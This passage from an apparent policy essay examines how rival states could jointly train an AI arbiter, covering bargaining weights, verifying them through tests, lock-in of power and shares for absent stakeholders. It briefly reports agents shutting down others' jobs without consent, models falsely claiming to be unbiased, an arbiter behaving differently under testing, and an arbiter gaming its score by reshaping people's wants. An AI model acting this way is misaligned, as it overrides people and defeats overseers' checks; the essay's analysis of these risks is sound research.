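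Their method also guarantees that no group ends up below the baseline, as long as the baseline is one of the models training could choose. Rivals would want this protection for their fallbacks. Nash's solution also provides it, but Han and colleagues point out that a group can lose under Nash's solution when new options become available, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution protects against. Here, the new options would come from using a more flexible type of model.

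These guarantees would not carry over easily to an arbiter. The proofs require conditions that simple statistical models meet, and Han and colleagues leave very large models as an open problem. The groups also do not negotiate. Researchers can measure prediction errors directly, but rival states would have to report what they value.

### One shared agent or one for each party?

Training one model to serve everybody may not be worth the trouble if each party's own AI can negotiate instead. In tests where people with different goals shared a limited resource, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a separate agent for each person, where the agents could message one another.

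The single agent usually did better than the team. When researchers shared a computing budget, one Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team. When programmers competed to get their code into a software release, the figures were 92% and 81%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. Some GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent.

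But better organization closed much of the gap. Teams of four or eight researchers beat the single agent once they had a leader told to maximize total value. In a test of scheduling urgent clinic patients, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Separate national AIs that follow detailed common rules may therefore lose less than the first results suggest.

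The tests measured the group's results, not whether an agent kept to agreed weights. The closest evidence comes from the software release, where some changes mattered more than others. The single agent put at least 97% of pairs of changes in the right order of importance, compared with 19% to 49% for the teams. A present-day model can evidently follow a ranking when it has all the requests. But these users described their needs honestly, and rivals would have a strong reason to call all of theirs urgent.

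### AI negotiators and the terms they reach

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents cross a board of colored squares, giving up a chip of the right color for each move. On some boards, one player could finish alone but the other needed help. The players could first negotiate a contract, which a separate program or model would enforce.

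The form of the contract strongly affected the division. When the players bargained over which squares to pay for, they often agreed to cover the same number each. The weaker player's average score was 68% higher than without a contract, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. When they bargained over points instead, 39% of the deals on these boards gave points to only one side. Contracts left in ordinary language sometimes led to worse results than having no contract. On boards where both players needed help, both finished 46% of the time with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a contract turned into code.

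Wyse and colleagues did not train their negotiators. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) argues that training on human bargains may pass on human failings. People often accept an early offer and leave gains unclaimed, and a model that learns from their deals does the same. Singh and colleagues built a system that proposes divisions and, in the last stages of generating each one, steers it towards the Nash solution and away from anything below a party's fallback. Every proposal then gave both parties at least their fallback. On Nash's measure, the system reached 54% efficiency on one set of human negotiations and 89% on another, 20 to 60 percentage points above models without the steering. An arbiter trained on the history of diplomacy would need similar correction, or it might learn to treat old imbalances of power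 as correct.

Giving an agent a principle does not ensure that the agent follows it. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents negotiate over scarce hospital resources. One could consult texts on an ethical theory, and in some trials the other had instructions to favor certain demographic groups over medical need. The first agent partly moderated its biased partner, and the final allocation could be fairer than either agent's own. But agents supplied with a theory did not consistently pursue it. The researchers used retrieved documents instead of training, so the result provides little evidence about how firmly training would instill a principle.

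### Why a weight is hard to find in behavior

If the parties can't read the weights in the finished model, they have to infer them from its choices. Those choices depend on each party's weight multiplied by how much the model thinks that party has at stake. One arbiter might give party A a weight of 0.6 and party B 0.4, and judge the stakes correctly. Another might weight them equally but overestimate A's stakes by half. Both would make the same decisions in every test. If engineers later corrected the second arbiter's estimates, A would lose a third of its influence relative to B, even though the weights had not changed.

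The parties can reduce this ambiguity by testing each reward model separately against new judgments from the party it represents. That still would not show whether the main model had learned to weight the reward models' scores as agreed. Asking the model would not establish this either, since some Claude models have falsely claimed to be unbiased.

Monitoring training may also miss the problem. Researchers often look for gradients that point in opposite directions, but in Lu and Jiang's math runs the gradients rarely conflicted, even as accuracy fell. Their own warning sign, a negative relationship between an objective's score and the total, almost never appeared either.

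Even accurate measurements apply only to cases like the ones tested. If an arbiter handled all 3,000 randomly chosen disputes correctly, the parties could be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar disputes wrong. They would learn much less about how it would handle a dispute over a weapon invented after they wrote the tests. An arbiter that recognized a test could also behave differently during it, as the Americans suspected of DeepCent-2 in *AI 2027*.

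### What a party could measure

A party could still catch many failures by testing the arbiter on invented disputes. Suppose the arbiter must award an indivisible prize, and the agreed weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. It should award the prize to A unless B's stake is more than 1.5 times A's. If it switches to B when B's stake is only 1.2 times A's, it is acting on weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. The parties could repeat the test with disputes over territory, trade and computing power, and the switching point should be the same each time.

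They could also count how often each side wins, but they would first need to calculate how often each should win under the agreed weights. If the ratio between the stakes ranges evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from 4 to 1 in A's favor to 4 to 1 in B's, an arbiter with the agreed weights of 0.60 and 0.40 gives A about 65% of the prizes, not 60%. An arbiter with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 gives A about 57%. Roughly 300 independent disputes would usually be enough to tell the two arbiters apart.

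For divisible resources, a better measure is how much each party actually gets of its agreed gain. If A gets 95% of what it would gain at the agreed optimum and B gets 60%, B is losing out even if the arbiter cites the right weights. Training the arbiter several times would show how much these figures depend on chance. Swapping the parties' names while keeping their stakes and assigned weights the same would reveal favoritism towards a particular country.

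Each party should write some of the tests itself and keep them secret until training ends, so that engineers cannot train the model to pass them. Testing could continue after deployment, with invented disputes mixed among real ones. The parties would then have to make the invented disputes realistic enough to fool an arbiter that might be far more capable than they are.

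## Do weights fixed at the founding freeze the balance of power?

If founders could train the agreed weights into an arbiter and confirm that the training had worked, those weights might outlast every government that signed the agreement. A party that was strong when the bargain was made would keep its large weight long after losing that strength. In the extreme case, the distribution of military power during one round of talks would decide who controls most of what civilization ever builds.

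No past settlement has fixed the balance of power permanently. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) lists the usual reasons: foreign armies invade, rulers grow old and die, new technologies favor new values, and soldiers turn on the governments they serve. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich," for example, lasted twelve years. An institution run by AI might avoid all of these threats. It could store its goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. In unfamiliar cases, it could start a fresh copy of the original system, which would not have drifted, and follow that copy's judgment. Finnveden and colleagues think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years. One way they mention for rivals to do this is to jointly design AI systems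 that enforce a compromise.

They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume somebody has solved alignment. They also admit they can't rule out every source of drift. But founders have to plan for an arbiter that works. Whether a working arbiter would freeze the founding balance of power depends on how far ahead the founders looked when they bargained, and on how long each could still withdraw.

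### Permanent terms are harder to agree on

Parties who expect the weights to be permanent will bargain over them differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models an agreement between states in two stages. The states first hold out against each other over the terms, and the delay hurts them all. Once they have a deal, each must resist the temptation to cheat. Fearon accepts political scientists' earlier argument that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of retaliation deters cheating. But he points out that such states also have more reason to hold out for a better deal.

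Suppose the resource in the running example yields an income of 1 every year. A and B lose a surplus of 0.20 for each year without a deal, or 0.10 each if they would have split it equally. They have settled everything except who gets the last tenth of the resource, and both value income a year from now at 0.95 of the same income today. Winning that tenth is worth about 0.45 if the deal lasts five years and 2.0 if it lasts forever. Each side loses 0.10 per year of holding out in both cases, so it has reason to hold out much longer when the deal is permanent.

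Some of the history fits. Governments usually agree quickly on joint action to steady exchange rates or on a peacekeeping mission, while border disputes and civil wars, whose settlements everyone expects to last, drag on. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the country should not give up its military advantage for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority ran out.

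Fearon offers these cases as rough comparisons, since nobody can directly measure how much a government cares about the future. Civil wars also last because neither side trusts the other to keep a settlement. He also doesn't expect deadlock every time. In one of his numerical examples, the better deal is 20% better than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year, yet they settle within a year about 63% of the time.

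An arbiter would bind its founders more tightly than any treaty has, so by this reasoning they would find it unusually hard to agree on its terms. Having more than two parties can make agreement easier, because the others can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out. France and Germany used this threat against Britain during the talks on the Single European Act. It would not work between two superpowers, because a deal would be pointless without both of them.

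### A shift in power that both sides expect

A party that expects to grow stronger is the most tempted to hold out. Suppose B's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in ten years, and both sides know it. Until they sign, each side earns a yearly income equal to its fallback, 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. In ten years their positions will have reversed, and Nash's solution will give B 0.58. Assume for now that A will not attack while it is ahead.

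Today's Nash division offers B a permanent 0.42. If B waits, it gets 0.32 a year for ten years and 0.58 a year after that. Let δ be B's yearly discount factor, the value today of one unit of income a year from now. Waiting is then worth as much to B as a steady income of

0.32 × (1 − δ¹⁰) + 0.58 × δ¹⁰.

Waiting is worth more to B than the 0.42 it is offered if δ is above about 0.91, so a reasonably patient government would turn the offer down. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.95, waiting is worth about 0.476 to B and 0.444 to A. With these fallbacks, signing now creates a surplus of about 0.08, and splitting that surplus equally gives B 0.516 and A 0.484. B gets more than half the resource even though it would probably lose a war today.

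B's permanent share is 0.42 + 0.16 × δ¹⁰. This is a weighted average of the 0.42 B could get today and the 0.58 it could get in ten years, and the later figure counts for more when the parties are more patient. The founding terms therefore already include any shift in power that everyone expects. The founders freeze their forecast, and the table shows what happens when it is wrong, again with a discount factor of 0.95.

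| What both founders expected | What happened | B's permanent share | B's share in a new bargain in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B rises | B rises | 0.516 | 0.58 |
| No change | B rises | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| B rises | No change | 0.516 | 0.42 |

When B rises as expected, it ends up with less than it could now demand, but it has no real grievance, because it received 0.516 during the ten years when its strength would have earned it only 0.42. The last two rows show the lasting mistakes, which could easily happen. In the 1980s, for example, many Americans wrongly expected Japan's economy to overtake their own.

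The founders may also disagree about the forecast. If B expects to rise and A expects no change, waiting is worth 0.540 to A and 0.476 to B. These add up to more than 1, so no permanent division would satisfy both, just as when each side expects to win a war. They could again bet on the outcome, with B getting 0.42 for ten years and then 0.58 if it has risen or 0.42 if it hasn't. But they would need a measure of strength that both sides will still accept in ten years.

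### When a party can still leave

So far the arbiter has held both parties to the deal whatever happened. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studied the case where nobody can enforce the deal. Two people have incomes that vary by chance but always add up to 1. Both dislike risk, so the ideal arrangement gives each a constant share, with whoever earns more than their share paying the difference to the other. But that person can keep the money instead, and the worst penalty for doing so is that neither ever helps the other again.

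With full commitment and shared beliefs, the efficient contract keeps its starting weights forever. When parties can leave, Ábrahám and Laczó (2014) state in *Efficient Risk Sharing with Limited Commitment and Storage*, the weights stay the same until one party would do better by leaving. That party's weight then rises just enough to make it indifferent between leaving and staying, and the new weights last until a party would again do better by leaving. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive contracts*, extend this method to a large class of contracts, in which the weights record the parties' past commitments.

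One of Kocherlakota's examples shows how far the weights might move. Each year a fair coin decides which party gets the entire income. Both parties have square-root utility and a yearly discount factor of 0.5, which makes them very impatient. For the party that wins the toss, leaving is worth 1.5 (1 now and 0.5 for the future) and staying in an equal division is worth about 1.41, so it would leave.

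The luckier party stays if it can keep 64% of that year's income, which gives it a weight of about 0.57. The parties swap weights when their luck reverses. The arrangement is still worth an average of 0.70 a year to each party, compared with 0.50 alone and 0.71 under an enforced equal division.

More patient parties can keep to fixed terms. With a discount factor of 0.9, any constant division that gives each party at least about 30% can last. If the founding deal gave one party only 20%, its share would rise to about 30% in its first good year and then stay there.

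Kocherlakota proved that this pattern is general. If the parties are patient enough to sustain some constant division, every efficient arrangement eventually settles on one. If they are not, the starting weights eventually stop affecting how likely each outcome is. The published version, Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996), makes the same distinction between patient and impatient parties. Founding terms that nobody enforces can therefore eventually lose all effect. Enforcement by an arbiter makes peace credible, but it could also make a bad bargain permanent.

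Either country could probably leave a real arbiter while it ran only a few chips, so the terms would have to keep up with changes in the countries' relative strength. Once the arbiter controlled most of the computing power and weapons, probably neither could leave. The most important date is therefore the day leaving becomes impossible, which may be years after the signing.

Suppose B accepted a share of 0.42 because nobody expected B to grow stronger, but its chance of winning a war then rose to 0.6 before the handover was complete. Fighting would now be worth 0.48 to B, so A would have to raise B's share to at least 0.48 to keep it in the agreement. If B grew stronger a year after the handover instead, it would get nothing extra. Both governments would know this, so each would try to be at its strongest just before the handover was complete.

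Shared property could help keep the parties together. In Ábrahám and Laczó's model, the parties build up joint assets that a party loses if it leaves, so the weights have to move less. In the coin-toss example, a common fund that yielded 0.125 a year would be enough to keep both parties in an equal division. For an arbiter, the fund might consist of jointly owned computing power. The model assumes that a party can't take the assets with it when it leaves, which would be hard to guarantee for a data center on that party's own soil.

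### How three institutions changed their members' shares

International organizations have also had to decide how much say to give members whose importance changes.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how slowly shares move when the members who would lose can block the change. A country's votes depend mainly on its quota, the amount of money it commits to the Fund. The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years, but a change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block one alone. In 2010 the members agreed to shift about six percentage points of the quotas towards large emerging economies, but the change took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress had approved it. China still has only about 6% of the votes, though it produces about a sixth of world output at market exchange rates. Under a review that ended in December 2023, every quota would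 rise by half, which would leave each member's share unchanged.

Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, used a formula instead. Under agreements that took effect in 1973, it recalculated members' investment shares every year based on how much each used the system. A larger share brought more votes on the board, up to a limit, but also an obligation to contribute more capital. The American share fell from 61% in 1964 to roughly a quarter by the 1980s, and after 1973 reducing it didn't require a vote.

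The European Union replaced bargained votes with a formula. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes in the Council, where national governments vote on EU law, and Poland had 27, though Germany had more than twice as many people. Under the Lisbon Treaty, most decisions instead need the support of 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council updates the population figures every year.

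Poland opposed the change. Its prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, argued in 2007 that his country would have had 66 million people if not for the Second World War. Poland also proposed counting the square root of each country's population, which would have reduced Germany's advantage. The change took effect in 2014, but until March 2017 any member could still ask for a vote under the old rules.

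These cases suggest that founders who want shares to change with circumstances should write a formula for adjusting them into the original deal, because those who benefit from outdated shares will rarely vote to give them up. Founders would still have to bargain over the formula. The comparison is limited because none of these organizations commanded its members' weapons, and a dissatisfied member could leave.

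### Ways to revise the weights

An arbiter could use an index in the same way, tying each party's weight to its population, economic output or computing power. But the parties could then compete to raise their scores. Suppose there are two parties, each party's share of the resource equals its share of total spending on the index, and the spending is otherwise useless. Each party would do best by spending a quarter of the resource's value, so together they would waste half of it, more than the fifth that a war destroys. If the index decided the split of only 20% of the resource and the rest stayed fixed, they would waste 10% of the whole.

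The choice of index matters as much as how much the index governs. Population is a fairly safe index because governments can't change it quickly, though they can miscount. Intelsat's index partly discouraged cheating, because a member that inflated its use had to pay for more of the system. An index of military strength would follow the balance of power most closely, but it would reward the arms race that the founders wanted to end. Computing power would have much the same problem if the parties could also use it to build weapons.

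Founders could instead schedule a new negotiation, and the most important clause would set out what happens if it fails. If the old terms stay in force, A can keep its 0.58 by refusing to negotiate, much as the United States can block changes at the IMF. If the deal lapses, a stronger B can get its 0.58. But both sides would then spend the years before the negotiation preparing for a fight, and it might end in the war that the arbiter was supposed to prevent.

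A coming review can also make the first deal harder to sign. Fearon describes a **relative-gains problem**, in which a state refuses a profitable deal because it fears the other side will gain more, turn those gains into power, and use it to extract better terms later. This fear makes sense only if the terms can change, as a review would allow.

Founders might soften both problems by having each failed review move the shares only part of the way towards the new Nash division. If the shares moved a quarter of the way, one failed review would raise B's share from 0.42 to 0.46. A could no longer block every change, and B would gain much less by arming for the review. The arbiter would still need a way to calculate the new division without the parties' agreement, so this rule would have some of the same problems as an index.

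Expiry is simpler, and Fearon's argument suggests that a short agreement would be easier to reach. But expiry suits a ban on one weapon better than an arbiter. After twenty years, each country's chips and defenses might depend on the arbiter, and the party better prepared to manage without it would have the advantage when it shut down.

A body of people could also revise the arbiter's terms. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a national AI model trained on a written constitution. Citizens suggest changes, and a committee of citizens and developers decides on them. The constitution marks each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording alongside the majority's, and the committee reviews it regularly. Keeping the minority's wording makes it easier to notice if the same group loses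 every time.

To test how well the process resists sabotage, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers, all assumed to be honest, held half of the seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the rest. When dishonest citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process remained reliable until they made up more than 55% of the population. When they flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process could tolerate a population that was 80% dishonest. Even with no dishonest citizens, the committee fell behind, and an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end.

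These results depend heavily on the trusted seats. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were dishonest and developers held only a quarter of the seats, almost everything in the typical constitution was harmful. Rival founders have no group they both trust. The simulated committee also needed only half the votes to pass a proposal, so if A and B each controlled 25 seats, either could pass any proposal alone. Raising the threshold would give each side a veto, as at the IMF. The simulation tested whether outsiders could hijack the process, so it offers little evidence about what happens when one founder becomes much stronger than the other. It also didn't include retraining a model on the revised text.

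The proposal suggests a useful division between what founders fix and what they leave open. Finnveden and colleagues similarly describe institutions that resist every change except those from a chosen source, such as a vote. An arbiter could protect its revision procedure as firmly as Consensus-1 in *AI 2027* protects its whole bargain, and let the weights change only through that procedure.

### Fixed terms as insurance

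The case for leaving some terms fixed is strongest for a party that expects to decline. In the earlier example, B's strength will rise in ten years. Suppose that A can attack while it is still ahead, that both sides are very patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, and that any deal they sign today can be renegotiated in year ten. A war now is worth 0.48 to A. If A signs, it can expect only 0.42 a year once B has grown stronger. Even if B gave A all the income for the first ten years, the deal would be worth only about 0.475 to A, so A would attack.

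B would like to promise that it won't use its future strength, but without an enforcer A has no reason to believe it. An arbiter that could hold B to permanent terms would solve the problem. A fixed equal division, for instance, would give A more than the 0.48 it expects from a war and B more than its 0.32. B benefits too, because the guarantee removes A's reason to attack.

Fixed terms also help cautious parties that don't know which of them will decline, since each prefers a guaranteed half to gambling on becoming the stronger side. The side that became stronger would later want to reopen the deal, so the guarantee is valuable only if the arbiter can refuse to change the terms.

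The founders could instead guarantee only part of the total weight, permanently reserving 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B and letting an index or a periodic review divide the remaining 0.20. A would then have no reason to attack today, and B could still win a larger share if it grew stronger. The arbiter would need to be able to hold B to the deal, since in year ten B could expect 0.48 from a fight and might be getting less.

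## What share goes to people who are absent or not yet born?

Guaranteed shares and reviews protect the parties that signed. An arbiter would also affect many who had no part in the bargain: citizens of other countries, animals, everyone born after the founding, and perhaps **digital minds**, meaning AI systems whose own interests matter morally. These are its **absent stakeholders**, and none of the methods for setting terms gives them anything directly. A weighted sum has terms only for the parties. Nash's solution counts each party's gain over its fallback, but the deal doesn't have to beat the fallback of a group that can't refuse it. A Pareto optimal outcome may be terrible for outsiders, because only the parties' interests count toward Pareto optimality.

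### A harm that nobody has to count

In an invented example, A and B would each gain 0.05 from a policy, and an outsider, C, would lose 0.5, measured on a common scale. C's loss is five times the parties' combined gain. An arbiter that gives positive weight to both A and B and none to anyone else would still adopt the policy, as would one that maximizes the Nash product of their gains.

The answer can change only if a party cares about C. If A gives C's loss a tenth of the weight of its own, it gains 0.05 and loses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it is indifferent. If A cares slightly more than that, it will object, but B can offer it part of B's own 0.05. If B doesn't care about C at all, it can compensate A and still gain until A gives C's loss a fifth of the weight of its own. The parties' concern for C adds up, so a tenth from each has the same effect as a fifth from A.

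In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn that setting weights by bargaining power comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". They add that it gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A well-meaning government could use bargaining theory to decide how to divide a resource with its rival, but not to decide how much it ought to care about a vulnerable third party.

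### Reserving a share for a trustee

The founders could admit C as a party and appoint a trustee to act for it. Levine and colleagues similarly include everyone a decision affects in the Nash product, whether or not they signed anything. An arbiter using that product would reject any policy that left C worse off than it would be without cooperation.

In the running example, A and B have fallbacks of 0.48 and 0.32, which leaves a surplus of 0.20. If C joins with a fallback of 0, Nash's solution splits the surplus equally among the three, giving A 0.547, B 0.387 and C 0.067. Both founders still do better than they would by fighting, but each gets 0.033 less than it would without C. C's share can't exceed 0.20, because at least one founder would then prefer to fight.

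A reserved weight is less dependable than a reserved share. The trustee would need just over 9% of the weight, with A and B holding the rest, to stop the policy that leaves C worse off by 0.5. But a weight doesn't guarantee any share of a divided resource, and if utilities are linear, a trustee with 10% of the weight gets nothing. Founders who want C to have a tenth of the resource should write that share into the terms.

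A party that appoints the trustee can add the trustee's weight to its own. Suppose A and B have weights of 0.4 each and the trustee has 0.2. If A installs a trustee who shares its preferences, A effectively has 0.6 and, in the linear case, gets the whole resource. B has the same incentive, so the two would fight over the appointment.

Choosing representatives at random would help. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose permanent assemblies of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens to advise governments on behalf of future generations. High pay and terms of about two years would make the members harder to corrupt. Ordinary citizens' assemblies have had influence. Ireland's, set up in 2016, led to a referendum on removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. For an arbiter, though, the founders would also have to agree on whom to draw from. If they chose only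 their own citizens, people in other countries would still be absent. If the founders were the United States and China, for example, that would leave out about four-fifths of humanity.

The trustee also needs to know what C wants. Simulated bargaining would not settle this, because whoever builds the model of C in effect chooses the trustee. Animals and the unborn, unlike people in third countries, could not correct a bad model of themselves.

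### Equal weight for every living person

Founders could avoid choosing a trustee by giving every living person the same weight. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes something close to this for an AI built by a single project. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, then act where those wishes agreed. Even so, a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

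Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines advising terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. He would tell them to include everyone and not to trust their present beliefs, so he thinks he should do the same. Rival founders are in a similar position, because each would want the other to follow that advice if only the other were building the AI.

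Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, defends counting only living people. This rule is simple, includes everyone in the current political process, and leaves out the dead, who can't withdraw their support. Infants and uncontacted tribes count too, because they will live in the future that results. Animals have no vote, but the AI would protect them if enough people's considered wishes favored it.

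A reader's comment on the page disputes that this line is an obvious place for everyone to settle. A rich person might want weights to follow current influence, while someone with many children might want to count future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, and considers this a strange way to prevent a conflict.

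Dividing resources equally among all people is a serious problem for rival states. Americans are about 4% of humanity, and a US government with a 60% chance of winning a war would not normally settle for 4% of the resources of space. It might accept that share if its wants were easy to satisfy. If 4% would give it 80% of everything it could want, it would accept the equal division, because a war would give it at most 60% on average.

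Shulman and Bostrom describe a more extreme compromise, in which digital minds that benefit unusually well from resources get 99.99% of them and humans get 0.01%. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90% as good as having everything, because such minds would make the world much richer. A party that wanted to shape the whole universe would be harder to satisfy with such a small share.

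Equal weights also leave open what happens if people can't agree. In a note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in one bargaining method, which makes a randomly chosen person dictator if bargaining fails. Suppose 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if the other 99% all want the same good future, the fallback's expected value for them is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The 1% could therefore demand all the resources in return for doing no harm.

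A majority of living people could also mistreat minds that have no vote, for example by making it legal to create artificial people and hurt them. As a safeguard, Arbital suggests giving the project's contributors a single yes-or-no vote on the result. For a jointly built arbiter, that vote would restore some of the founders' special power.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Founders could also ask which terms they would choose if they didn't know whose lives they would lead. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this device but reached different rules. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that a rational person would maximize average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's version, in which people behind a "veil of ignorance" know general facts about society but not their own talents, wealth or beliefs. Rawls also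 gave them no basis for estimating their odds of ending up in any position. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, then arrange economic inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible.

If A, B and C are equally large groups, Harsanyi's rule rejects the policy under which C loses 0.5, because it lowers the average by about 0.13. Rawls's rule also rejects it if C is already the worst off. But the two rules can favor different divisions of resources. Suppose one division gives A and B 0.60 each and C 0.10, and another gives A and B 0.35 each and C 0.30. If these numbers measure both income and utility, Harsanyi's rule selects the first, because its average is 0.43 rather than 0.33, and Rawls's rule selects the second.

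Rawls contrasted his version of the social contract with John Locke's, in which people know their own sex, race and wealth when they agree to form a state. Most of them could rationally give up their political rights to gain the benefits of government, leaving a small class of propertied white men in charge. Founders of an arbiter would also know their own positions.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement can't bind anyone. Rawls replied that the exercise helps people work out what their own convictions about justice require. The exercise could therefore guide founders who already want to be fair, but it would put no pressure on the others. Real uncertainty can push A and B somewhat toward fair terms with each other, as when neither knows who will make the next discovery. It doesn't help C, because both founders know they won't be left out.

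### People who do not exist yet

John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber those alive today by thousands or millions to one. If every person, present or future, had equal weight, everyone now living would together hold about a tenth of a percent of the total or less, which no founding government would accept.

Rawls's method had trouble with future generations. Mogensen explains in *The good news about just saving* that the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance want as much as possible for themselves and know that they all belong to the same generation, so self-interest gives them no reason to save for later ones. Rawls later proposed that they should choose the savings principle that any generation would have wanted earlier generations to follow. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (2024) defends this answer against the objection that it ignores the first generation,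 which has to save without having inherited anything. The founders of an arbiter could make a similar complaint, but it would be weak because they inherited the science that made the arbiter possible.

Rawls's just savings principle doesn't specify how much founders should set aside. According to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Just Savings Principle*, Rawls thought that nobody could yet put precise limits on the savings rate, but that extremes could be ruled out.

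Including future people behind the veil also raises the **non-identity problem**. Today's decisions affect who will be born, so people who owe their existence to a decision can't easily complain that it made them worse off. *The Intergenerational Original Position* (2017) considers placing one generation, actual people from several generations, or all possible people behind the veil, and argues that no plausible choice both solves the problem and gives acceptable principles. A trustee for future people would face the problem constantly, because the arbiter's decisions would help determine who those people were, how many there were and what they valued.

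The formula can favor larger or smaller populations. Suppose the arbiter can bring about a future with 10 billion people who each have a utility of 0.9, or one with 100 billion who each have 0.2. If every future person adds weight, the totals are 9 billion and 20 billion, so the arbiter chooses the larger, worse-off population. If all future people share one fixed weight, it compares the averages and chooses the smaller population. Philosophers have argued about this choice for decades, and the founders would be making it even if they thought the formula was a technical detail.

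John and MacAskill's most ambitious proposal is a second legislative chamber devoted to future generations, which would have to approve every law. Its members, again chosen at random, would receive pensions that depended on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. The members serving at that time might judge this, knowing that their successors would judge them in the same way. John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and note that Israel's commissioner for future generations lasted only from 2001 to 2006 and Hungary's only from 2008 to 2012, which suggests that such powerful offices don't easily survive a change of government.

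An arbiter could protect such a chamber from hostile governments, but the arbiter's influence on later generations might weaken the pension scheme. If it raised people to be satisfied with whatever they had, they would judge the earlier members generously. A more modest proposal would require a "posterity impact statement," a public assessment of long-term effects, before any major decision. This would give future people no power, but it could help if A and B care about them and haven't noticed a harm.

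Founders could instead leave some resources unallocated and have the arbiter guard them until later generations decide how to use them. Nobody would have to guess what those generations will value, and the founders might give up very little. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, all income after the first hundred years is worth only 0.6% of the total to A and B, compared with 37% at a factor of 0.99. Impatient governments should therefore be the easiest to persuade, and governments that want to use the distant future for their own purposes should be the hardest.

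The arbiter would have to be able to protect the reserve from the founders' successors, who would find it much more tempting in year 100 than the founders did. The terms would also need to include rules for who could claim the reserve. Otherwise the strongest party on the date it opened could take it all.

### Copying and weight per head

Giving weight to each person rewards whoever can make more people. Suppose parties A and B have equal populations, so each has half the weight. If A doubles its population by copying digital minds, its weight rises from 50% to 67%. At ten times its original population, it would have 91%. A could therefore gain control of the arbiter by buying computer hardware, and B would have to start copying minds too to keep its share.

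Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones." A society could, for example, make each creator share a single vote with their copies. A's weight would then stay at 50%, but each mind in A would have half as much say as each mind in B.

Making copies share a vote conflicts with the intuition that equals should be treated equally. Shulman and Bostrom accept that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. Founders could respect this principle by treating protection against harm separately from votes on the arbiter's aims. Copies would share a vote, but a rule against cruelty would protect each one fully.

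Material support is harder to arrange, because if every digital mind could claim the same basic income as a human, the payment might have to fall below what a human needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring creators to post a bond that covers the new minds' needs, or using permits to limit the creation of new minds.

A party could also get around the sharing rule by designing new minds that agree with it but aren't copies of anyone. To prevent this, the founders could fix the total weight of each founding population. But then, if a country grew through ordinary births, each of its citizens would have less say. Counting human births but not manufactured minds would be a workable compromise at first, but it would become harder to apply once people could upload their minds or raise digital children.

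### Founders' values or their successors'

The founders also have to decide whose values a party's weight stands for. Suppose A's founding government wants to keep other planets wild, but eighty years later nearly everyone in A wants to settle them. If the arbiter follows the founders' values, it will overrule the people it is supposed to represent. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and observes that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. An example on Arbital has the ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

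The arbiter could follow the members' later values instead, but it might then influence those values. If it is scored on whether people get what they want, it could improve its score by teaching them to want less. A party's own government might also be tempted to influence its members' values. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is acceptable to design new minds so that they will consent to an arrangement, and compare this with genetically engineering children to hold particular attitudes.

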